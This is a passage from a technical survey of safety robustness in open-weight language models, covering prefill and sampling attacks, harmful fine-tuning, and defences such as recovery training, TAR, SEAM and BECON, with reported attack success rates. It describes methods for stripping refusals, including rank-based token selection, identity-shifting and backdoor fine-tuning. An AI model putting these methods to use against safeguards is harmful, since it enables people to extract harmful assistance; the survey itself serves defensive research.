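| Prefill, ordinary refusal training | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Prefill, after recovery training | 1 | 0.03 | 3% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Recovery training helps a lot against an attacker who stops at 100 samples, but it mainly increases the number of samples an attacker needs. An even chance of success takes about 1,155 samples instead of 69, which is not much of an obstacle for someone running a small model on their own computer. A low rate per sample is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless it comes with a stated number of samples. To keep the chance of any harmful response below $\delta$ over $N$ samples, the rate per sample $p$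 has to be below roughly $\delta/N$, which is one in a million for a 1% chance over 10,000 samples.

The last row of the table assumes that every request has the same 3% chance of a harmful continuation. An average of 3% could also mean that 3% of requests always produce one and the rest never do, in which case drawing more samples would not help the attacker. Tests that draw one continuation per request cannot distinguish these cases.

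In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about $q$ in practice. They sampled responses at a temperature of 2.0 to prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses under greedy decoding. In total, 43% of samples diverged from the greedy response within four tokens. About half of these switched to other refusal wording, so roughly a fifth of all samples did not begin with a known refusal. But about 93% of samples on the same benchmark were refusals overall, which suggests that many responses with an unfamiliar opening still refused.

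The risk was considerably higher over ten samples. Across seven models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, between 14.5% and 38.2% of refused prompts produced at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so these figures are not attack success rates.

Howard and colleagues also propose a way to lower $q$ without training. The server first generates the beginning of a greedy response. If it looks like a refusal, the server finishes and returns it. Otherwise, the server discards it and samples normally. This cut the share of refused prompts that got a coherent non-refusal in ten samples to between 1.5% and 11.9%. The check could help a provider that wants to offer high temperatures, but anyone running the weights themselves can skip it.

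### Recovery training against changed settings

Qi and colleagues tested whether recovery training also protects Llama-2-7B-Chat when an attacker varies the sampling settings. For each request they tried 20 temperatures up to 1.0, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, or 49 settings if they varied each parameter separately. They drew one output per setting and kept the one an automatic scorer rated most unsafe.

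Attack success fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the usual 330 instructions and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct, the request set from the paper that introduced the attack. These are large improvements, but we can't tell how much came from a lower $r$, because the training also included ordinary refusals, which could have lowered $q$ too. The test also used a fixed, fairly small number of samples, and the 11.3% would probably be higher with more.

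### Harmful tokens that stay near the top

Random sampling picks a token with probability 0.001 about once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who chooses the tokens can pick it every time. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (Vega and Singh, 2026) uses this to attack models that recovery training had taught to refuse after a prefill. The attack starts with a harmful prefill, then selects harmful tokens from the 20 most likely at each step, even if refusal tokens are far more probable. It extracted harmful content from these models. The formula $p=qr$ does not apply to this attack because it assumes that tokens are sampled at random.

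The recovery-training loss helps explain the weakness. At each position, it depends only on the probability of the next token in the written refusal. If that token has 97% probability, the loss is the same whether the 19 next most likely tokens continue the harmful answer or begin other refusals. Training can therefore make refusal very likely while leaving a harmful continuation as the second most likely option.

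Vega and Singh instead aim to match the token ranking in the distribution that the recovery examples are meant to teach. After a harmful prefill, words suited to a refusal should rank at the top, and harmful continuations should rank well below them. Their method, PRESTO, pursues this indirectly by penalizing attention to the harmful prefill tokens. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. A model that takes little information from the prefill tokens is less likely to continue them, so all the harmful continuations should fall in rank together.

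PRESTO improved the mean StrongREJECT score under this attack by a factor of 4.7 at best across three popular open models. StrongREJECT gives a refusal zero and scores other answers by how specific and convincing they are, so a lower score means less useful harmful material. The ratio does not show how much harmful detail remained, and someone with the model's weights could also search below the top 20 tokens. Still, the attack shows that a high probability of refusal after a prefill is weak evidence of robustness against someone who controls token selection, so developers should also check the ranks of harmful tokens.

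### How success grows with more samples

The most direct recent evidence on repeated sampling comes from Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, without rewording the requests or prefilling the responses. For each request they generated one greedy response and 10,000 samples at temperature 1.0. The table shows the share of requests with at least one response that a judge model rated harmful.

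| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of these models look almost equally safe when they answer once, but they differ greatly after 10,000 samples. Llama-3.1-8B initially did better than Qwen2.5-7B but fell behind after 1,000 samples per request. Comparing two models at one sample can therefore rank them in the wrong order for an attacker who samples more than once.

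The choice of requests also matters. Struppek and colleagues used their own requests and stricter judging. They found that within 115 tries, Llama 3.1 8B failed on most requests, but some much larger models almost never failed. The high rates in the table are therefore not typical of every open model.

Judging errors also accumulate. If a judge wrongly labels one harmless response in 10,000 as harmful, a request that never gets a harmful answer has a 63% chance of counting as a failure after 10,000 samples. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 unchanged requests 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. The measured attack success depended heavily on the judge. It was 100% when they counted any response without a standard refusal phrase, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that scored how specific and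 convincing the answers were. Their own informal reading put it at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. But all three automatic methods had given 0% with one response per request, so even the lowest figure shows a substantial weakness that a single try would miss.

Testing for rare failures takes many samples. A hundred harmless responses in a row show only that $p$ is below 3%, at 95% confidence. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that refusal decisions flipped for 19.4% of prompts at a temperature of 1.0, and it recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Ten samples may be enough to classify how a model usually responds to a prompt, but they would almost always miss a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

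Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They steer the model's activations away from refusal, draw samples $y_1,\dots,y_k$ from this unsafe version $u$, and correct for how unlikely each response was under the original model:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{u(y_i\mid x)}\,J(x,y_i).$$

A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely under the steered model than under the original counts for a thousandth as much. One variant takes the first tokens from the steered model and lets the original finish. This forces the departure from refusal that a low $q$ makes rare, and the weighting then corrects for its rarity. The estimates agreed well with those from ordinary sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

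The estimated chance of a harmful response also depends heavily on the exact wording of the request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million. The highest estimate among 25 ordinary paraphrases of the question was 28%. An attacker who can reword requests as well as manipulate decoding may therefore need very few samples.

Differences between requests also make it hard to extrapolate from a small test. The formula with $N$ in the exponent is accurate for one unchanged request, because each response uses fresh random numbers. Applying it to an average over many requests overestimates success, because the average includes requests on which attacks hardly ever succeed. Results reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* fit this pattern, though they concern instructions hidden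 in material the model reads. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had the same 4.7% chance, attacks would succeed 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

Estimating each request separately leads to the opposite error. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated probability of zero, even if it would fail once in 500. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that this approach missed the true success rate at 1,000 attempts by 12.04 percentage points on average. They instead fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the success probabilities across requests. If $A(n)$ is the share of requests broken within $n$ attempts, this gives

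$$1-A(N) \approx \big(1-A(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where a small $\alpha$ means that many requests are very hard to break. If 60% of requests fail within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, about 84% should fail within 1,000. This reduced the average error to 1.66 points. The attempts in these experiments varied the prompt as well as the sampled response, so the fitted values do not carry over directly to unchanged requests.

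In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes that $\alpha$ stays constant. In experiments on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew. Biroli's alternative statistical model has fewer extremely resistant requests, so the share of unbroken requests eventually falls faster than a fixed exponent would predict. It extrapolated successfully from at most 100 altered versions of each prompt to 10,000. Both statistical models assume that every request has some chance of success, however small. The data cannot settle whether this is true, because Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful response to 82% of requests in 10,000 samples, and the probability for those requests could be zero or too small to detect.

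## What robustness to fine-tuning means

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, unlike prefills and altered sampling, and produces a new model that may behave quite differently from the one the developer tested. A claim that a model is robust to fine-tuning therefore covers every model that someone could make from the released weights with certain kinds and amounts of training.

### A formal definition

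Let $\theta$ be the released weights. A training procedure $A$ specifies everything that affects the result, including the data and their order, the loss, the optimiser, the learning rate, which weights may change and the number of steps. Running it gives new weights $A(\theta)$. Let $\mathcal{A}_B$ be a stated set of procedures that fit within a budget $B$, and let $f$ measure how harmful a model's responses are. The released model is robust to these procedures if

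$$f(A(\theta)) \le \phi \quad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A}_B.$$

The threshold $\phi$ and the idea of a budget counted in training steps come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024). The paper recommends setting $\phi$ to the harmfulness of the safety-trained model before any attack. A looser standard only requires the defended model to end up less harmful than an undefended one after the same attack. The paper accepts this standard as a first research goal but not as an actual defence.

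They also distinguish strong resistance, where harmfulness never passes $\phi$ however long the attacker trains, from weak resistance, where passing it takes more training steps than the attacker can run. *Representation Noising* (2024) defines the weaker goal as maximising the minimum number of steps an attack needs to succeed. Only weak resistance is realistic against someone who has the weights, because enough training could overwrite them entirely. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, accordingly exclude attackers who would spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since such attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

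Some defences have a different aim. They let the attacker train the refusals away but try to ensure that the resulting model is useless. If $u$ measures general capability and $u_{\min}$ is the least that would be of use to an attacker, the condition becomes

$$f(A(\theta)) \le \phi \quad \text{or} \quad u(A(\theta)) < u_{\min} \qquad \text{for every } A \in \mathcal{A}_B.$$

A developer could satisfy either condition by releasing a model with random weights, so a useful defence has to meet further requirements. Rosati and colleagues require the defended model to remain about as capable as the original, and the protection to hold for harmful data that the developer did not have. They add an optional requirement that the model learn harmless tasks about as quickly as before. Without this, ordinary users would have a reason to remove the defence.

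As with prefills, the word "every" makes the standard strict. An attack that fails may only have had a poorly chosen learning rate.

### Three cases

How much a defence has to withstand depends on who runs the training.

| Case | Who chooses the data | Who chooses the loss and settings | When a defence can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | A user with no harmful aim | The user or a service | Before release, and during or after training if whoever runs it cooperates |
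| Harmful data sent to a service | The attacker | Mostly the provider | Before, during and after training |
| Weight-holder | The attacker | The attacker | Only before release |

In benign fine-tuning, the defence only has to survive ordinary data and settings, because nobody is trying to defeat it. A fine-tuning service faces attackers, but it can filter their data, change the loss and test the finished model before anyone uses it. Without such measures, an attack can be very cheap. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an early case in which researchers used ten harmful examples to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20.

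Someone who has a model's weights can run any procedure that a user or a service could run, and many others. They can also try dozens of settings and keep the best result. A model that is robust to them is therefore also robust in the other two cases, given the same budget, but robustness to poisoned data in a service is little evidence of robustness when the weights are open.

### Why a few steps are enough

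Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, using 64 examples per step. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The full attack, 25 passes through the data, reached 88.9%, so nearly all the increase came in the first six steps.

They also measured the loss and the size of its gradient at each position in the harmful answers. Both were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones. They then let the fine-tuned model answer new harmful requests and compared its next-token distributions with the original model's. The distributions differed most at the start of the response.

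This is expected if the original safety training was shallow. Training has the largest effect on tokens that the model gives low probability, and after safety training these are the first words of a harmful answer. The attacker's fine-tuning therefore mostly changes the same few predictions that safety training did, and it doesn't need to teach the model much else.

Harmless data can have a similar effect. When Qi and colleagues trained the same model to summarise dialogues, attack success reached 22.1% after ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. With a dataset of database queries, it was 13.6% after ten steps and 14.9% at the end. The gradients were again largest at the first tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat tends to open helpful answers with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples go straight to the answer. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large corrections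 to these openings also disturb the model's refusals.

The effect of a change to the training supports this. Raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which makes the earliest corrections smaller, reduced attack success after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the summaries were just as good. The same change did not help when the model was trained on the 100 harmful examples, after which attack success was 89.4%. The loss of safety from benign data also varied a lot. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost almost no safety on the same datasets, and Llama-2-7B-Chat lost little when trained on mathematics problems.

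A provider that runs the training can protect the first tokens directly. Qi and colleagues propose a loss that multiplies the usual gradient at position $t$ by

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At first the two models agree and $w_t$ is 1. As training makes a token more likely than it originally was, $w_t$ shrinks towards zero, and it shrinks sooner when $\beta_t$ is large. With large values for the first five tokens and small ones afterwards, attack success after training on the harmful examples fell from 88.9% to 4.6% for Llama and from 81.6% to 1.9% for Gemma. Small values everywhere left it at 86.2% for Llama. Large values everywhere cut it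 to 0.5%, but a Llama model trained on mathematics problems then solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 41.7% under ordinary training. The protection depends on the provider, because a weight-holder can go back to the ordinary loss. Even within a service, fine-tuning that leaves the refusal opening intact can defeat protection of the first tokens, as Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed in *No, of Course I Can!*

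### TAR: training against simulated attacks

For open weights, the developer has to build the protection in before release. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, does this by attacking the model repeatedly during its own training. It starts from a model that already refuses and then repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for up to 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
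2. At several points in the simulated attack, measure a tamper-resistance loss, $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$, on the attacked copy. For refusal, this is the DPO loss on pairs of responses, which is low if the copy still prefers the refusal to the harmful answer.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss at the attacked copy, but use it to update the original weights.
4. In the same update, include a second loss that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. Then discard the copy.

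The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\, L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $A$ is a simulated attack drawn from a chosen set. The retention loss combines ordinary next-token prediction with a penalty for changing the model's internal activations on harmless text.

The third step uses an approximation. Computing the exact gradient would require tracking how a small change in the original weights alters every step of the simulated attack, which takes far too much computation for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed change $\Delta$ to the weights, so that $A(\theta) = \theta + \Delta$. The gradient computed at the attacked weights can then be used directly to update the original weights.

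The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ makes a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried maximising the attacker's own training loss in experiments on restricting dangerous knowledge, the model learned to make that loss very high for the first few simulated steps, but the loss stayed low at later ones. Maximising the entropy of the attacked model's predictions, which keeps it uncertain about every next token, worked better and eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the run.

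TAR worked much better for knowledge than for refusal. On multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without a defence. With TAR it averaged 35.2% after 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, while the other defences averaged over 60%. For refusal, attack success after five fine-tuning attacks averaged 63.9% with TAR, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Part of the difference may come from the refusal version's different loss and much shorter training (100 updates instead of 750). TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

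TAR's protection lasted well beyond the 64 simulated steps. It withstood one biosecurity attack for 500 steps regardless of the order of the attacker's data, but at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on that order. Longer simulated attacks gave longer protection. Protection also depended on the kind of attack. Attackers who trained an early version on harmless data and then on harmful data recovered an average score of 58.7%. After the researchers added a short version of this attack to the simulations, the score fell to 29.7%. Developers can patch known weaknesses this way, but attackers can look for others after release.

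Tamirisa and colleagues also note that when TAR kept dangerous knowledge low after an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge was low too. The second condition above describes those cases better than the first. A user could therefore damage the model by accident if their training data included some of the restricted material.

### SEAM: making harmful training destroy the model

Wang and colleagues make this damage the goal. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that learning harmful answers undoes its general abilities. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. SEAM minimises the cosine of the angle between them,

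$$L_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|},$$

which is $-1$ when they point in opposite directions. If an attacker takes a small training step of size $\eta$ along $-g_a$, the loss on harmless answers changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_a \cdot g_b = -\eta\, \|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|\, L_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta).$$

When the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so the model gets worse at harmless tasks as it gets better at harmful ones.

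A short attack might succeed before doing much damage. SEAM therefore adds an unlearning loss, $L_{\mathrm{ul}}$, that makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps and each step does more damage. A third loss, $L_{\mathrm{up}}$, trains the model on refusals to the same harmful requests. The total is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\mathrm{ul}}(\theta) + \alpha L_{\mathrm{up}}(\theta) + \beta L_{\mathrm{sd}}(\theta).$$

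All three are necessary. Without the refusal loss, the model scored close to chance on general tests even before an attack, and without the cosine term, an attack left its abilities largely intact. Minimising the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so SEAM estimates their effect by shifting the weights slightly and computing the gradients again.

The defence had little effect on ordinary use. Llama-2-7B averaged 50.8% on four general tests with SEAM and 51.6% without it, and the defended model could still learn several harmless tasks about as well as the undefended one. Wang and colleagues tested the protection by building the defence with seven categories of harmful material and attacking with seven others. The table shows the average harmfulness score from a classifier and the average score on the general tests.

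| Attacker's learning rate | Undefended, harmfulness | Undefended, capability | SEAM, harmfulness | SEAM, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 3.8 | 50.9 |
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9 | 11.7 | 49.7 |
| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2 | 1.5 | 47.7 |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8 | 0.0 | 33.7 |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 26.6 |

Strong attacks destroyed the defended model's abilities, as intended. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10 while its capability stays above 30. None of the attacks in their main comparison met both conditions, but the weakest attack in this table narrowly did. SEAM also worked when harmful examples made up a small part of otherwise ordinary training data. At the highest share of harmful examples tested, harmfulness reached 76.6 without the defence and 9.5 with it, and capability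 barely changed.

The equation for the attacker's step is accurate only close to the released weights. As training moves the model away from them, the two gradients change and may stop opposing each other. An attacker can also include harmless data to preserve the model's abilities. Wang and colleagues tested one version of this and report that SEAM still worked, but they leave attacks designed to get around the defence to future work.

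Neither TAR nor SEAM trains on prefilled responses. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports harmful answers from models with either defence, obtained without fine-tuning them.

### How defences do when attackers tune their settings

Developers of defences usually report much better results than independent testers do. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside tests supported only several hundred. One reason is that developers choose the attacks they test against. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier re-examination in which changes as small as a new random seed or learning-rate schedule overturned conclusions about TAR and *Representation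 Noising*, a defence that pushes the model's activations on harmful answers towards random noise.

TamperBench lets the attacker search for good settings. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering. Two train on ordinary data, six train on harmful data in various forms, and one alters the model's internal activations without changing its weights. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings. They kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test.

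The limit on lost capability prevents broken models from counting as successful attacks. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that counted as most harmful scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. It complied with harmful requests but could hardly have given much useful help.

All 21 models failed, with the most harmful attack on each scoring above 0.74 out of 1 on StrongREJECT. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training data with the style of a known jailbreak. It averaged 0.84 across models. Plain fine-tuning on harmful answers averaged 0.82, so more elaborate attacks gained little. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and needs much less memory, averaged 0.81.

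In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.83 and 0.81 for the 8-billion-parameter versions. The developers' post-training made no consistent difference. Post-trained Qwen3 models generally ended up somewhat less harmful than their base versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models were slightly more harmful, apparently because they wrote better answers.

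Two of the five defended models did better in some respects. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, it had already cut the model's accuracy on the general test from about 45% to 18%, and only about eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Since StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, some of the apparent protection may come from the model being less capable. The other defense, CRL, trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless material apart. It reduced average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but the average under malicious attacks was 0.85 with or without it.

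Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models themselves. No defence withstood the full range of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. TAR lowered average harmfulness under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

Defences did better against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One defence, Booster, trains the model so that a simulated harmful step reduces the loss on harmful data as little as possible. When the researchers tuned Booster against this attack, it cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A tuned version of TAR cut the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, all these models scored at least 0.82. The weak attack resembles what a fine-tuning service might face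 if it filters out most harmful data, so Booster might be worth using there even though it does almost nothing to protect open-weight models.

TamperBench covers defences that rely on refusal and leaves out those that keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by filtering its pretraining data.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues argue that these failures have a common cause. They surveyed 15 defences and sorted them into anchoring defences such as TAR, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, and self-destruction defences such as SEAM, which try to make that learning ruin the model. In both groups, the developer prepares for a limited attacker, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for a fixed number of steps, and nothing maintains the protection once the attacker exceeds those limits.

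The newest anchoring method shows how such protection can be local. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, try to place the released model on a plateau, where the loss on harmful answers, $L_H$, is nearly flat. A training step of length $\rho$ in the attacker's best direction changes that loss by about

$$L_H(\theta') - L_H(\theta) \approx -\rho\, \|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|,$$

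so their method, BECON, penalises this decrease and thereby makes the gradient small. It also makes the loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others, which can slow gradient descent. Earlier work had relied on uneven curvature alone, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that an attacker can still make fast progress if the gradient is large. Their proofs assume a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which language models do not have. They report robust defence in their experiments, both with mixed data and against attackers who train only on harmful data with varied settings. Still, a plateau may have an edge, and an attacker who trains for long enough may reach it.

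To see what longer training does, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used LoRA to train the model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, or 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on 1,000 new requests and capability on 600 general questions. They attacked the undefended models the same way.

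In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. An increase of 0.022 is hardly a successful attack, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model at 0.528, so the defences made little difference by the end of training. These scores are not comparable with TamperBench's because the requests and attacks differ.

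The attacks often left the model's abilities intact. One defence, Vaccine, trains the model to keep refusing when its internal activations shift. When Llama-2-7B-chat with Vaccine was attacked at the highest learning rate, its harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its capability from 0.451 to 0.537. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that in most cases current defences delay harmful fine-tuning instead of preventing it. Their curves suggest the delay is often short, since in most defended runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over roughly the same amount of training as in the undefended model.

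The clearest exception was VAA, which gives extra weight to the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. On Zephyr-7B-β, it kept harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, at all three learning rates. But the defended model started out much less capable, scoring 0.425 compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, and its score fell to 0.378 at the highest learning rate.

Some other attacks succeeded but also made the model less capable. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, about the level of guessing, so the attacker did not end up with a useful model. On Zephyr with CTRAP, a self-destruction method, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell much less, from 0.574 to 0.501. The model was still fairly capable after the attack, although CTRAP is meant to ruin it in that case.

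The study may overstate the robustness of the defenses it tested and understate what other defenses can achieve. Each run used one random seed and the same harmful dataset, and an attacker who varied the data or the loss might have done better. VAA might also have failed on Zephyr after more than 3,375 steps. The researchers tested neither TAR nor SEAM. SEAM might last longer than the two self-destruction methods they did test, CTRAP and SDD, which do not set the harmful and harmless gradients against each other as SEAM does. TamperBench did not include SEAM either, so SEAM's resistance to a long attack with well-chosen settings remains an open question.

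## Does training against prefills protect against fine-tuning?

A simple argument suggests that training against prefills should also protect against fine-tuning. Prefills work because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response, and fine-tuning removes refusals quickly because it has to change little beyond those tokens. Recovery training extends the effect of safety training deeper into the response, so it should make both attacks harder. Qi and colleagues reasoned this way when they proposed shallow alignment as a common cause of several weaknesses, although they called it only a likely cause of the weakness to fine-tuning.

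The prediction holds fairly well for some models later trained on harmless data, but only weakly for models trained on harmful data. Checking each premise helps explain why.

### Do both attacks exploit shallow alignment?

For prefills, the evidence is strong. For fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues relied on the large gradients and large changes that they found at the first few tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, tested the idea more directly. They fine-tuned a safe model on a custom dataset and compared the result with two reference models, the safe model they had started from and a version they had deliberately trained on harmful data. For each token in the dataset they computed

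$$\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{safe}} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\text{unsafe}},$$

where the two terms are the fine-tuned model's divergences from the safe and the unsafe reference. A high value means that fine-tuning has moved the prediction away from the safe model and towards the unsafe one.

The largest shifts were at the first few tokens, as they should be if the argument is right. But tokens in the middle and near the end of responses also shifted, including some ordinary words. Li and colleagues then left the first five tokens of every response out of the training loss. This made the model somewhat safer than ordinary fine-tuning did, but they describe the gain as minor, and the model learned its task less well. Training on later tokens may weaken safety directly, or it may change the opening indirectly, because the model uses the same weights at every position. Qi and colleagues,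 using other models and data, got much better protection from a loss that limited changes to the first five tokens, so the importance of later tokens probably depends on the set-up.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured a refusal margin at the first position, which is the model's highest score for any token from a list of refusal words minus its highest score for any token from a list of compliant words. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with extra safety training, the margin was positive by the last layers. After training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, the margin no longer became positive. The refusal score still rose from layer to layer, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher.

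They also started the fine-tuned models' answers with a short apology. This cut attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in one model, so fine-tuning had done nearly all its damage to the opening of the response. In another model, attack success fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. That model still often gave harmful answers after apologising, which means fine-tuning had also changed how it behaved later in the response.

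*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports that a model under a prefill attack represents the request as harmful just as strongly as it does when it refuses. Prefill attacks and fine-tuning therefore both seem to leave the model's recognition of harm in place and prevent that recognition from producing a refusal. But only fine-tuning changes the weights, so a defence against one won't necessarily hinder the other.

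So the first premise is roughly right. The second, that recovery training makes alignment deeper, is true mainly in situations the training covered. Recovery-trained models resist harmful openings of about the length they were trained on, but do worse when the harmful text is longer or, as Lyu and colleagues found, when it comes later in a refusal. The conclusion also doesn't follow directly from this premise, because depth describes the weights the developer releases, and fine-tuning changes those weights.

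### What happens to direct requests

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both their recovery-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and the original model with the ordinary loss, then compared the two. They used three attacks. The first trains the model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The second, identity shifting, trains it to describe itself as absolutely obedient and to open its answers agreeably. The third plants a backdoor by training the model to give harmful answers to harmful requests when a trigger phrase is present and to refuse them otherwise. They also fine-tuned the models on three harmless datasets. The table shows attack success on the usual 330 instructions, first without and then with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over ten steps.

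| Training data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Original, warm-up | Recovery-trained, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor, with trigger | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| Mathematics problems | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

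Recovery training helped in every row without a warm-up. The effect on harmless data was large. The recovery-trained model still wrote summaries and solved mathematics problems about as well as the original, so a failure to learn doesn't explain the effect. On harmful data, the model still answered more than half of the requests after recovery training. The backdoor attack worked almost as well as before, and with a warm-up it worked slightly better.

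When a provider uses a warm-up, fine-tuning on the harmless datasets reduces the original model's safety only a little, so recovery training adds much less protection.

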